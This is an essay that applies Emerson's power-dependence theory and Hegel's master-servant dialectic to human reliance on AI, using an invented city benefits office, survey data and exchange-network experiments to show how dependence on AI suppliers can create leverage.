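# Dependence on AI as a source of power: Emerson's power-dependence theory, Hegel's master and servant, and human reliance on AI

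## Power, dependence and reliance on AI: the basic terms

Power-dependence theory, which the American sociologist Richard Emerson set out in 1962, holds that one party has power over another to the extent that the second depends on the first for something it wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel had described a related reversal in 1807, in which a master who lives by a servant's work comes to need the servant. Both ideas bear on societies that delegate production, administration and the handling of knowledge to artificial intelligence (AI). If people come to need these systems, somebody may gain power from that need, even if nobody planned it.

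In this invented case, a city benefits office once employed forty caseworkers, who read applications, checked documents and decided who qualified for help with rent. Five years ago the office bought an AI system that does all of this. The caseworkers retired or found other jobs, and the office did not replace them. The six remaining staff can run the software, but none of them has ever decided a case by hand. Now the system's supplier says it will double its yearly fee.

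The office can refuse, but applications would then pile up while it hires and trains caseworkers or moves its records to a rival product. If refusing would cost more than the higher fee, the office will probably pay. For the same reason, the company could probably get other concessions, such as a longer contract or the use of applicants' records. The office also has bargaining power if it is the company's largest customer, because the company can hardly afford to lose it. The applicants are in a worse position than either, because the city has only one benefits office. The AI system itself has made no demands, although the company's bargaining power comes entirely from work that only the system now does.

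### Power, influence, reliance, dependence and leverage

Emerson defines power as the amount of resistance in one party that another could overcome, so a party can have power without using it. The company had power over the office before it wrote the letter, and would have had it even if it had never written. Influence is an actual change in what someone does or believes, however it comes about. It doesn't require power, since a stranger with no power over someone may give advice that changes their mind.

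*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) distinguishes two easily confused senses of power. "Power to" is the ability to get things done, while "power over" is a relation in which one party can get another to do what it would not otherwise do. The benefits office gained "power to" when it bought the system, since six people can now handle the work of forty. The same purchase gave the company "power over" the office. An organization can therefore become more capable and easier to pressure at the same time, and productivity figures will reflect only the first change.

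Lazar measures one party's power over another by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of the other party's life it affects) and its concentration (how many people are subject to the same holder). The company's power over this office is high in degree but narrow in scope, since it affects only casework. If the company also supplies two hundred other cities, its power is concentrated too.

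Reliance means using a system for a task, whether or not good alternatives remain. Researchers who study how people work with AI often define it more narrowly. In *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024), Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues treat reliance as observable behaviour, typically following the system's advice, and overreliance as following wrong advice. They distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude. Their example is a judge who uses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. The judge may distrust the program after a bad experience but still base sentences on it, perhaps because there is no alternative.

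This is close to what Emerson meant by dependence, which rises with how much a party wants what another provides and falls with how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere. Reliance turns into dependence as the alternatives get worse or more expensive. Suppose the company had sent its letter in the first year, when the system already handled every case, but the forty caseworkers were still on the payroll. The office used the system as much then as it does now, but depended on it far less because it could have turned it off and gone back to the old way within days.

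Leverage is power that comes from another party's dependence and could be used to obtain concessions. Not all power comes from dependence. Lazar imagines a woman who threatens to have a man's arm broken unless he hands over his firm's secrets. She has power over him, but she supplies nothing that he needs. The company's power over the benefits office, by contrast, consists entirely in its ability to stop helping.

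### The parties

Five parties recur in cases like this one:

- The AI system is the trained software that produces the decisions, predictions or text.
- The developer builds the system. The company that sells the finished product may rent the underlying model from a larger developer, in which case the seller is itself a dependent party.
- The deployer is the organization that puts the system to work, here the benefits office.
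- The user operates the system. In the office that means the six remaining staff; with a public chatbot it is anyone who types a question.
- The affected person lives with the result. An applicant for help with rent may never touch the system or know that it exists.

A controller is any company, government or person able to supply, change or withhold the system. A system can have more than one controller. The developer is usually one, and so is a government with the legal authority to order the developer to stop. It is harder to say whether the AI system could ever hold power in its own right. According to Lazar, that depends largely on whether the people who design or deploy the system keep effective control of it.

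### Frequent use is not yet dependence

Psychologists and management researchers have begun to measure dependence on AI directly, and several distinguish it from use. *The Positive Effects of Employee AI Dependence on Voice Behavior* (2025), which builds on Emerson's theory, defines usage by how often and how intensively employees work with AI, and dependence by how essential and irreplaceable they consider it. In its first experiment, 172 people in the United States played consultants advising a lemonade stand. Half worked with an algorithm that recommended changes to the recipe, and half worked alone. Those who worked with the algorithm then reported a slightly stronger sense of power towards a supervisor, 3.49 against 3.28 on a five-point scale. The proposed explanation, following Emerson, is that someone who can get guidance from a machine needs the boss less. If so, dependence on AI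 can reduce dependence on a supervisor, an effect that is easy to miss when looking only at the AI supplier. But the groups differed in whether they used AI, and the second group could do the same task without it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of dependence.

A better test measures dependence and use in the same people, as Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) did in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*. They wrote a 22-item questionnaire with statements such as "I can no longer manage complex academic tasks without the assistance of AI", and gave it to two samples of 400 students. In the second sample, they compared the scores with several measures of use. Dependence had a correlation of 0.37 with frequency of use, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so how often students used AI accounted for about 14% of the variation in their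 dependence. Time spent using AI accounted for little more than 1% (a correlation of 0.12). The variety of uses was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.48.

Overall dependence rose with how often students used AI, but two of its four components did not rise steadily. Emotional dependence (unease without AI) and cognitive dependence (letting AI do the thinking) peaked among students who used AI three or four times a week and were lower among those who used it five or more times. Wu and colleagues suggest that the heaviest users may have come to treat AI more as a tool, but this is a guess, since the study relied on a single round of self-reports.

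This scale also measures something different from what Emerson meant by dependence. One item describes a student who could finish the work without AI but cannot resist using it. Agreeing with that item raises the dependence score, yet the student has an alternative and might turn to it if the supplier doubled the price. The scale can also miss dependence, since a student may feel self-sufficient until the service goes down. Feeling dependent is therefore only indirect evidence of whether a student has alternatives.

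The meaning of "dependence" varies between studies. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners. They counted people as dependent if they had built a tool into their routine because it was useful, and this was mainly what respondents described. Many turned to a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) before documentation or colleagues, but still checked its output. As the terms are used here, most of that is reliance, because the documentation and colleagues are still available. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026), which concerns another such questionnaire, likewise treats dependency on language models as not necessarily dysfunctional.

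*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring dependence in Emerson's sense. It analysed 1.5 million exchanges with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025, and graded reliance by what would happen without the system. The scale runs from users who treat AI as one tool among many and function normally without it to users who cannot get through the day without it. The top grade was rare, appearing in more than one in 10,000 conversations but fewer than one in 300, which was the rate for severe vulnerability, the most common of the severe conditions the study tracked. These figures describe personal dependence. They are weak evidence about organizational dependence, such as that of the benefits office, because an early filter removed purely technical uses and an organization that cannot do its work without a system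 has no reason to tell a chatbot so.

### How much people rely on AI in late 2026

The Census Bureau estimates that 25.0% of American business establishments use AI and that 28.2% expect to use it within six months (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Among computing and publishing firms, the share using it is above 60%. Some of the growth since 2023 comes from a change in the survey question. The Bureau at first asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. When it began to ask about any business function, the share jumped to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

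The polling company Gallup found in August 2026 that 16% of US employees used AI every day in their jobs, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but was between 8% and 17% in most other industries. In Gallup's November article *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most notice no change in mental effort.

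Reliance on AI at work looks smaller when measured by hours rather than by people. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, cites a national tracker in which 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May, but that use took up only 6.3% of all working hours. In a summer survey of 38,375 adults, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 9% of workers saved eight hours a week or more and accounted for over half of all the hours saved. If heavy dependence exists at work, that group is a sensible place to look for it.

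But none of these figures measures what would happen if the AI went away. A translator who switches every day among three interchangeable chatbots counts as a daily user but could easily drop any one of them. A firm that runs its payroll through an AI system once a month counts as an occasional user, even if it can't stop because nobody left there knows how to do payroll any other way. The surveys also miss people who depend on AI indirectly, such as the applicant for help with rent, who may use no AI at all. The headline shares also don't show how many of those businesses ultimately buy from the same few developers, which strongly affects how concentrated any leverage would be.

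Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. This is the nearest thing to a check on the benefits-office scenario, and it suggests that offices that have let nearly all their staff go are probably uncommon so far. But a steady headcount is only partly reassuring, because people can stay on the payroll while they lose the skills that would make them an alternative to the system.

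To find leverage in a particular case, one has to ask who depends on the system, who can withhold it, and who makes demands. Those who depend on it are those who would lose most if it stopped and have the poorest substitute. These may all be different parties. In the city, the office and its applicants depend on the system and the company can withhold it, but the demand might come from a third party, such as a national government that tells the company which applicants its system must turn away.

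## Emerson's theory: why one side's dependence is the other side's power

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) treats power as a property of the relation between two parties. Emerson objected that sociologists were asking who a town's powerful people were and ranking them, as if power were a trait like height. Someone who dominates one acquaintance may give way to another, so it means little to say that a person "has power" without adding over whom. The software company in the benefits-office case may be able to dictate terms to the office and still have to accept whatever terms the developer of its underlying model sets.

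The parties can be people or groups, so the theory can cover two friends, a lender and a builder, or a city office and its supplier. Emerson leaves out skills, wealth and other personal traits because a trait that matters in one relation may be worthless in another.

### From dependence to power

For Emerson, A depends on B if B can help or hinder A in reaching something A wants. Two things determine this dependence, written Dab: how much A values the goals that B helps it reach (A's "motivational investment") and how available those goals are outside the relation. The drawbacks of the alternatives also matter. Another job offer makes an employee less dependent on their present employer, but not by as much if the new job means a long commute.

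Emerson wrote that dependence is directly proportional to motivational investment and inversely proportional to availability, but he claimed only the direction of each effect and left the exact function to later research. So a second supplier need not halve anyone's dependence on the first. He also counted rewards people get from a relation without consciously seeking them, so a party can depend on another without knowing it.

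Writing Pab for A's power over B, Emerson connects power to dependence with two equations:

Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. People sometimes call power the "inverse" of dependence, meaning that the two words describe the same relation from opposite ends, as "parent of" and "child of" do, not that one is the reciprocal of the other. If B's dependence on A is 4 on some scale, A's power over B is also 4. A's dependence on B doesn't change that figure, because it determines B's power over A. A can therefore be very dependent on B and still have a lot of power over B.

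The concession need not resemble the thing supplied. Emerson imagines someone drawn into crime by a person they depend on for love and respect. In the benefits-office case, the applicants' records would be such a concession. Emerson adds that this kind of power becomes visible only when the stronger party demands something the other would rather refuse.

### Why equal dependence does not cancel power

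A power advantage is the difference between the two parties' power, Pab minus Pba. Emerson defines cohesion as the average of the two parties' dependence on each other. If two casual friends depend on each other to degree 1 and two inseparable friends to degree 9, neither friend in either pair has a power advantage, but cohesion is 1 in the first pair and 9 in the second. Emerson's example of a highly cohesive relation is Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, two students who committed a murder together in Chicago in 1924. Each could get the other to do a great deal, and their equal power did not reduce that influence.

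Lawler and Yoon, in *Commitment in exchange relations*, tested what such a bond does to behaviour. They predicted that people with more equal power and more total power over each other would come to feel like a unit, and three laboratory experiments supported the prediction. Committed partners tended to stay together despite attractive alternatives, gave each other token gifts and contributed to joint ventures. This complicates Emerson's account a little, because people in a close relation may leave good alternatives unused, and an outsider who counted those alternatives would then underestimate each partner's hold on the other.

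### The third playmate

Emerson shows how power can shift without anyone planning it by describing two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates. They enjoy playing together and contribute equally, so they settle into fair habits such as taking turns. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B.

A now has someone else to play with, so A depends less on B, and B's power over A falls. B still depends on A as much as before, so A's power over B is unchanged. At first, A's advantage comes entirely from B's loss of power, although nobody has done anything to B. Their behaviour changes gradually, as B more often finds that A is out with C and begins to agree to proposals from A that B used to refuse. A notices this and comes to feel like the leader. Emerson stresses that none of the children needs to understand what is happening.

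A supplier that keeps adding customers is in A's position. Its first customer may use the product exactly as before and still have less bargaining power each year, because the supplier needs its business less.

### Balancing operations and cost reduction

Emerson expected unbalanced relations to be unstable, because an advantage invites its holder to use it and the weaker party then looks for relief. He calls a change that reduces a power advantage a balancing operation. There are exactly four, because there are two dependences and each has two determinants. If B is the more dependent party, they are:

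1. B comes to want less of what A provides. In the playground, B loses interest in playing with other children. Emerson calls this withdrawal.
2. B finds other sources of what A provides, for example by making friends with a fourth child.
3. A comes to want more of what B provides. This usually happens because B gives A status, such as praise, prestige or extra pay.
4. A loses its alternatives. This usually happens because B and C form a coalition and deal with A as one party.

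A friendship between B and C can serve either the second or the fourth operation. If they just play together when A is busy, each gains an alternative to A. They form a coalition only if they act jointly towards A, so that A can no longer turn to one when the other refuses. Emerson cites trade unions as an example and explains authority in the same way. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty backs the demand. If the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the lecturer.

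Cost reduction eases the weaker party's discomfort but leaves the imbalance in place. Emerson's example is a woman who badly wants to date and a man who takes her out only now and then. If he presses her to act against her values, she can reduce the cost by changing her values so that giving in hurts less, but she remains just as exposed to his next demand. If she instead loses interest in dating and puts her energy into a career, she reduces his power. To an outsider, changing her values can look like the end of the conflict. Staff at the benefits office who at first hated handing over applicants' records might come to regard it as normal, but the office would be no freer to refuse the next request.

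There is some evidence of balancing outside the laboratory. *Resource Dependence Dynamics* examines mergers between advertising agencies that shared clients, which left those clients with one supplier instead of two. The study predicted that clients would withdraw, depending partly on their alternatives, and found that the mergers provoked reactions. But Emerson does not specify which balancing operation will occur in a given case, or whether the weaker party will simply get used to its position, saying that this depends on the circumstances. Almost any response to an imbalance therefore fits the theory in hindsight, which makes the balancing part harder to test than the two equations.

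### The group of five

Emerson explains how groups come to have status rankings by imagining a group of five members and giving each relation a number. The group depends most on member A and least on member E. All five care equally about belonging, but he assumes the members this group values most would also be welcome in other groups. A can therefore leave easily, while E has nowhere else to go.

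| Member | Group's dependence on member | Member's dependence: start | After status is given | After withdrawal | Group's power advantage: start | After status is given | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

At the start, the group is most likely to lose A and B, the members it most needs. It responds by giving them special status, which they would give up by leaving, so they come to depend on the group as much as it depends on them. D and E remain at a disadvantage until they care less about belonging. Groups that keep taking in newcomers at the bottom may never reach that last stage.

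In the final stage nobody has a power advantage, but the members' ties to the group differ widely in strength. Cohesion was 3 in all five relations at the start, but is now 5 between A and the group and only 1 between E and the group. E gained equality by ceasing to care about the group, which can now ignore E just as easily.

Emerson argues that scarcity does much to determine how people rank in a group. He asks whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find, and he favours the second explanation. He also reports two experiments of his own, without giving figures. People conformed more when they cared more about the group and less when other groups accepted them. In groups with changing membership, both the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked members conformed strongly, which matches the middle stage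 of his table.

### Putting a number on dependence

Emerson gave no way to calculate dependence in a real case. The following version is a simplification of his idea, and he did not propose it:

dependence = value of the current supplier − (value of the best alternative − cost of switching)

Suppose the benefits office pays the company $1.5 million a year and is planning for the next three years. These invented figures are in millions of dollars, after fees and wages:

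| Option | Value over three years | Cost of switching | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current system | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Move to a rival product | 7.2 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Hire and train caseworkers | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The rival is the best alternative, so the office's dependence is 7.5 − 2.5, or $5 million. Doubling the fee would cost the office $4.5 million over three years, which is less than $5 million, so it is better off paying. In the first year, when the caseworkers were still on the payroll, going back to them might have cost only $0.1 million. The office's dependence would then have been 7.5 − 5.9, or $1.6 million, and it could have refused the same demand.

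The company's dependence is calculated the same way. Suppose the company makes $1.5 million from the contract over the three years and could replace the office with a new customer worth $0.7 million. Its dependence on the office is $0.8 million, so its power advantage is $4.2 million and the cohesion of the relation is $2.9 million.

The $5 million is a ceiling rather than a forecast. Karen Cook and Toshio Yamagishi, who extended Emerson's theory to networks, argued in 1992 that bargaining should settle where both sides depend on each other equally. Here that would take a fee increase of $2.1 million over three years, which leaves each side with $2.9 million to lose. If the company instead got its full $4.5 million, it would become the more dependent side, with $5.3 million to lose compared with the office's $0.5 million.

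The value of the alternatives matters as well as their number. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The value of exchange*, Molm and colleagues found that people had more power over a partner when their dealings with others were worth more, and that this effect was about as strong as the effect of having alternatives available at all. The formula is still crude. It assumes that the office knows what each option is worth, and it puts a numerical value on things that Emerson meant to include, such as affection and respect.

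### Experiments on people who could not see their position

Starting in the 1970s, Emerson and Cook tested the theory in the laboratory. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016) describe the procedure that became standard in *Social Exchange Networks*. Experimenters randomly assign people to positions in a network, where they bargain with their neighbours over how to divide a fixed sum. The two sides exchange offers until they agree or time runs out, and a pair that fails to agree gets nothing. In most of these experiments, each person can complete only one deal per round.

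In Cook and Emerson's 1978 experiment, everyone had the same number of possible partners, but in some networks deals with one central person were worth more than deals among the others. The central person kept earning more than the others in those networks, while the gap shrank to almost nothing in networks where all deals were worth the same. The inequality arose before participants knew about it. When Cook and Emerson later told them how unequal their earnings were, the stronger ones asked for less and the weaker ones asked for more, which reduced the inequality. Concern for fairness evidently limits how far people will use an advantage they can see.

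Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi went further in 1983 with a network of five people who did not know its shape or their own place in it. The logic is easiest to see with five people in a row. The person at each end can deal only with their neighbour. The person in the middle has two possible partners, but each of them can deal with someone at the end instead. Every possible deal includes the second or the fourth person, so those two never need to go without, while at least one of the other three always does. The middle position is therefore weak, even though it looks the most important on a diagram. In the experiment, too, people who had a partner with nobody else to deal with came to take the larger share, although none of them could have worked out why.

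This mechanism works even if people don't understand the network and notice only their own results. *Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks* (Skvoretz and Zhang, 1997) reports that the leading theories assume people who keep finding partners raise their demands and people who keep missing out lower them. This is the playmate story under controlled conditions, and the best evidence that power can grow out of dependence without anyone intending it.

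In a three-person experiment by Cook and Gillmore in 1984, the two weaker people formed a coalition when they could, and did so more often when the power imbalance was larger. The coalition and the strong person then divided the profits almost equally, as one would expect from Emerson's fourth operation.

The theory has done worse at predicting exact shares. Neuhofer and colleagues report a 2008 comparison of ten theories of exchange in which Cook and Yamagishi's version came ninth. David Willer, one of the two researchers who ran the comparison, had helped develop the winning theory, but ninth is still a poor result. The rival theories agree that a person's position affects what they earn but disagree about the formula. Emerson's claim about direction is therefore much better supported than any number derived from it, including the $2.1 million above.

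These results also may not hold elsewhere, because the participants were dividing small sums under rules they could not change. Most of the experiments used binding agreements, whereas in much of social life people do favours without knowing whether they will get anything back. Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999), in *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, expected people to use power less when they traded favours, but their results only partly supported this.

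### Is the theory circular, and does it leave out force?

One objection is that the theory explains nothing. If an observer decides that the office depends on the company because it paid the higher fee, and then explains the payment by that dependence, the reasoning is circular. Emerson calls the equality of power and dependence a premise. Researchers can test whether power rises with motivational investment and falls with availability, but they must measure investment and availability before the bargaining starts. The experiments do this, since the experimenter decides in advance what everyone's alternatives are worth. The ninth place in the 2008 comparison suggests that predictions of this kind can fail.

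The objection is stronger outside the laboratory. Emerson concedes in a footnote that, when a group depends on its members, investment and availability can be impossible to separate, because groups come to value whatever used to be scarce. Before the company made its demand, an analyst of the benefits office would have to get quotes from rival suppliers or find out how long the office could run without the system.

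Another objection is that threats of violence, such as the broken arm in Lazar's example, are hard to fit into the theory. Emerson thought his notion of dependence covered nearly every kind of power, and one could say that the victim depends on the attacker for an unbroken arm. But this blurs a useful distinction between needing something from someone and being threatened by them, since finding another supplier does nothing to stop an attacker. Peter Blau, who developed a related theory at about the same time, treated force separately in *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964). He argued that people who need a service can offer something in return, get it elsewhere, take it by force or do without. If they can do none of these, they must obey the provider in return, and repeated one-sided help turns into power.

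Molm (1997), in *The structural determination of power use*, reports experiments comparing the power to reward with the power to punish. People in every position rarely punished, and those with an advantage used it, as Emerson had assumed they would, only when it was an advantage in rewards. In another chapter, *Dependence and risk*, she explains that people use reward power as a by-product of looking for other partners. Someone with good alternatives spends time elsewhere, and the neglected partner offers more. Punishment has to be deliberate, and *The effects of coercion* adds that fear of losing the partner, dependence on the partner and norms of fairness all discourage it. When Molm changed the conditions so that people used either kind of advantage, rewards and punishments had equivalent effects. Emerson's logic can therefore be extended to punishment, but the claim that power can operate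 without intention applies mainly to withholding benefits.

### Imbalance and mutual dependence pull in different directions

Emerson defined both power advantage and cohesion in 1962, but later research on organizations often conflated them. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, separated them again while revising resource dependence theory, which applies similar ideas to firms. They called the difference between two parties' dependences power imbalance, and their combined level mutual dependence. A firm that depends heavily on another can try to remove that dependence by merging with it, so they studied mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. They found that mutual dependence made mergers more likely and power imbalance made them less likely.

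The weaker firm in an unbalanced pair has the most to gain from a merger, but the stronger firm profits from the existing terms and has little reason to agree. In Gulati and Sytch's (2007) summary of the argument, mutual dependence gives the weaker firm a better chance of overcoming that resistance. A study that measured only how much the weaker firm depended on the stronger might therefore find no effect, because it would mix the imbalance that discourages mergers with the mutual dependence that encourages them. The result also counts against Emerson's expectation that imbalance tends to correct itself, at least when correcting it requires the stronger party's consent.

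A power advantage can hurt the party that holds it. Piskorski and Casciaro argue that imbalance makes the weaker side feel unfairly treated, so the two sides deal with each other less often and create less value together. This loss grows faster as mutual dependence rises. For example, if two equal partners would create $100 of value and get $50 each, but an unequal pair creates only $60, the stronger partner gets just $42 even with a 70% share. Data on profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported the prediction that, beyond some level of mutual dependence, the stronger side would do better with less power.

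## Hegel's master and servant, and what carries over to AI

Emerson explained how one party's need gives another party power, but he said little about how years of being served affect a person. The classic source on that question is Hegel's story of the master and the servant, which fills only a few pages of the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). In that book, Hegel takes up one outlook after another and tries to show that each fails by its own standards. English writers often call the pair master and slave, but Arthur (1983), in *Hegel's Master-Slave Dialectic and a Myth of Marxology*, points out that Hegel's word *Knecht* means servant.

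### The passage in order

In Hegel's account, two self-conscious beings meet. Each is sure that it is free and independent, but this remains a private conviction until the other acknowledges that being as free. Hegel calls this acknowledgment recognition and regards it as a condition of self-consciousness, so neither being can do without it. In the translation annotated in *Hegel and the Master-Servant Dialectic* (Blunden, 2007), a self-conscious being exists as one "only by being acknowledged".

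Each then tries to prove that it cares more about its freedom than about staying alive, so it risks its own life and tries to kill the other. But a fight to the death can't give either of them the recognition it wants, because a dead opponent can't recognize the survivor. One of them then discovers that life matters to it as much as freedom does, and gives in. It becomes the servant, and the other becomes the master.

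The master now puts the servant between himself and the things he wants. The servant works on soil, wood and raw food, which resist being used, and the master enjoys the finished product. The servant also acknowledges him as superior, but this is worth little because the master wanted acknowledgement from an independent being, and by winning he made the only other person in the story dependent. Hegel calls this recognition "one-sided and unequal".

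Fear and work, meanwhile, change the servant. During the struggle he feared for his whole existence, which shook everything he had taken to be fixed. Afterwards he has to work on things that he may not consume. Hegel describes work as desire held in check. The servant's effort goes into an object that lasts, whereas the master's enjoyment ends as soon as he has eaten. The servant sees in the object that its shape came from him, and so finds that he has a mind of his own in labour that seemed to belong entirely to someone else. Hegel insists that this takes both fear and work. Someone who shapes things without ever having felt that fear acquires only "a piece of cleverness which has mastery within a certain range".

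In Hegel's book, the stage after master and servant is the outlook of the Stoics and Sceptics, who look for freedom in their own thinking, as Arthur explains. Hegel says that this inner freedom is compatible with any social position, so a servant can have it and remain a servant. Many people remember the story as ending in a revolt, which Love of All Wisdom's *How not to read Hegel* (2019) lists among the common falsehoods about the passage. Hyppolite's *Studies on Marx and Hegel* (1973) gives a much stronger version than Hegel's, in which the slave who works "ends by dominating the master". Hegel's own text supports a claim about which of the two develops further, but he says little there about who ends up giving the orders. Anyone who predicts that AI will come to rule people because servants end up ruling masters is therefore relying on something like Hyppolite's version.

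### Three claims that often get mixed together

Retellings of the passage tend to combine three claims. The first, failed recognition, is that the master cannot get worthwhile acknowledgement from someone he has subdued. The second, material dependence, is that he comes to need the servant's work. The third, formation through work, is that the servant develops by working on things, while the master, who only consumes them, does not.

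None of these implies the others. A master with admiring friends of his own rank might still go hungry without his cook. A master who cooks well himself might still get nothing from his cook's praise. And a cook can become very skilled in the service of someone who could easily hire another cook.

The best-known modern reading comes from Alexandre Kojève, who lectured on Hegel in France in the 1930s. He stressed the master's failure to win recognition and the slave's formation through work. According to Boucher (1998), he considered recognition the key idea of Hegel's whole philosophy. *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* quotes him as saying that the master has the pleasure of not working but never gets the satisfaction for which he risked his life, so mastery is "an existential impasse". The way out is the slave's work. In extracts in Understanding Society's *Kojève on freedom*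 (2019), Kojève says that people realize themselves only by working, because the finished product lets them see their own idea made real. The master stays tied to the world as he found it and perishes if it does, while the slave can go beyond it. The master also needs the slave's labour to live comfortably, but this matters much less to Kojève's argument.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève* describes the lectures as more an original reinterpretation, drawing on Marx and Heidegger, than an exegesis of Hegel. Arthur is harsher. In 1939 Kojève published a free translation of the passage with his own comments mixed in, under a line from Marx about labour as the essence of man. Yet Marx never mentions the master and the servant in his 1844 critique of the *Phenomenology*, although he praises three other sections. Arthur thinks the servant's work mattered to Hegel for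 its effect on consciousness rather than for what it produced. When Hegel told the story again in his *Encyclopaedia*, he left out the worker who finds himself in his product and emphasized shared needs and fear, so he seems to have dropped the idea of formation through work that Kojève and his followers stressed most. Magrì (2016), in *A Note on Some Contemporary Readings of Hegel's Master-Servant Dialectic*, also objects to the common practice since Kojève of treating the chapter as a free-standing essay on society.

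### Whether dependence defeats the master

The claim that the master depends materially on the servant is the closest to Emerson's theory, but philosophers disagree about whether Hegel was making it. In *What's Wrong with the Master?*, a paper for the Aristotelian Society, Saunders starts from two prominent interpretations, by Stephen Houlgate and Robert Stern, in which the master wants complete independence but cannot have it. Part of Houlgate's argument is that nobody can be a master without a servant to dominate. Saunders replies that this is dependence only in a very thin sense. In his example, a passer-by who kicks his bicycle every day "depends" on him for a bicycle to kick, but this gives him no power over the passer-by.

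Saunders accepts that the master depends on the servant more seriously for work. But in a footnote he asks whether the master would wither away if the servant stopped working, or could do the work himself but prefers not to. In Emerson's terms, a master who could easily feed himself depends little on his servant.

Even serious dependence is a failure only for a master who minds it. Saunders quotes Frantz Fanon's 1952 description of a master who laughs at the slave's consciousness and wants work from him, not recognition. He also quotes Allen Wood's observation that dominating others increases the master's freedom in the ordinary sense, since it removes obstacles to getting what he wants. Masters can also get recognition from one another. Robert Brandom compares the master to a celebrity whose fame depends on the admiration of fans he despises. Saunders answers that such a person can find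 another celebrity, and the two can scorn the fans together. He concludes that Hegel refutes only a master who wants total independence or who wants respect from the people he dominates. He says mastery in general is wrong because it wrongs the slave.

Cunniff, in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, rejects both standard readings as ungrounded in the text. He argues that the master fails because of how his ends relate to his means. Aristotle described the slave as a living tool, and Hegel's master wants the unconstrained power that comes from controlling such a tool completely. Because mastery becomes his highest end, he places absolute value on owning something that he also regards as a mere means. Cunniff compares him to King Midas, who got what he asked for in a form he could not use. On this reading, the master would fail even if he could look after himself.

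This reading probably applies to few users of AI, since most want the system as a means to something else. The benefits office, for example, wanted applications decided, and it got that. The reading would fit a ruler who wanted perfectly obedient machines just to be obeyed.

Saunders and Cunniff give no reason to doubt that a person can come to need a servant's work, but they do question whether needing the work means defeating oneself. The office never aimed at independence, so its dependence is not a failure by its own standards until it loses something it cares about, such as the money for a doubled fee. A Hegelian warning about AI therefore has to specify what is lost through dependence.

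### Coeckelbergh's vulnerable, alienated and automated masters

In *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015), the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh argued that the main problem with robots and AI is that humans remain masters, and that automation threatens to make them vulnerable, alienated and automated masters. Earlier warnings had long focused on the risk that these technologies would enslave humans.

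The vulnerability comes from material dependence, since people who hand a task to a machine are exposed to its failure. Alienation means losing direct contact with the world. In the uni:view interview *There will always be a place for humans*, Coeckelbergh says that losing skills need not be a problem. He cannot ride a horse, for example, and nowadays that does not matter. He worries more that people with many machines between themselves and their surroundings relate less to other people and to nature. A cyclist cannot relate to the driver of a self-driving car as another social being, because the driver is an algorithm. He also describes motorists so busy following a navigation device that they miss what is beside the road. The device resembles an automated master because it directs every turn, even though the motorist chose the destination.

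Masters of machines still have to keep the automation running, but Coeckelbergh doesn't count monitoring as work, because by work he means mixing one's labour with nature. He does count repairing the machine, which gives the repairer practical know-how. This definition is too narrow for offices. The forty caseworkers never mixed their labour with nature, but they dealt all day with material that resisted them, such as an applicant whose circumstances fitted none of the rules. If work means dealing with that kind of resistance, his point about monitoring holds for the six remaining staff, who see the difficult cases on a screen only after the system has decided them.

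The degree of delegation matters too. A surgeon using a remotely controlled robot still performs most of the operation, and a robot on another planet lets people explore a place they could not reach themselves. Coeckelbergh grants that such machines can reduce distance, but he thinks that some alienation remains and that the operators depend heavily on the technology.

He also distrusts the vocabulary of masters and slaves, including his own use of it, and gives several reasons in *Hacking Technological Practices and the Vulnerability of the Modern Hero*, a reply from the same year to commentators on another article. The story suggests that dependence grows by itself and that people cannot shape it, and it leaves little room for more equal relations. It also begins with two separate parties who then become connected. But humans have always made and used tools, so there was never a master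 without technology, and it is hard to say where the human ends and the servant begins.

The point about fatalism seems right, since the office could have kept ten caseworkers. The point about tools is weaker. Humans have always used tools, but they don't depend on all of them equally deeply. The office depended on telephones and filing systems long before it bought AI, but it could have replaced the supplier of either without losing the ability to judge an application. In this case, we can also identify the year in which the dependence began to grow.

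Coeckelbergh still finds the master-servant vocabulary useful because it draws attention to relations among people, including power and unemployment. He suggests that the real servants may be programmers and other technical people, whose know-how everyone else increasingly depends on.

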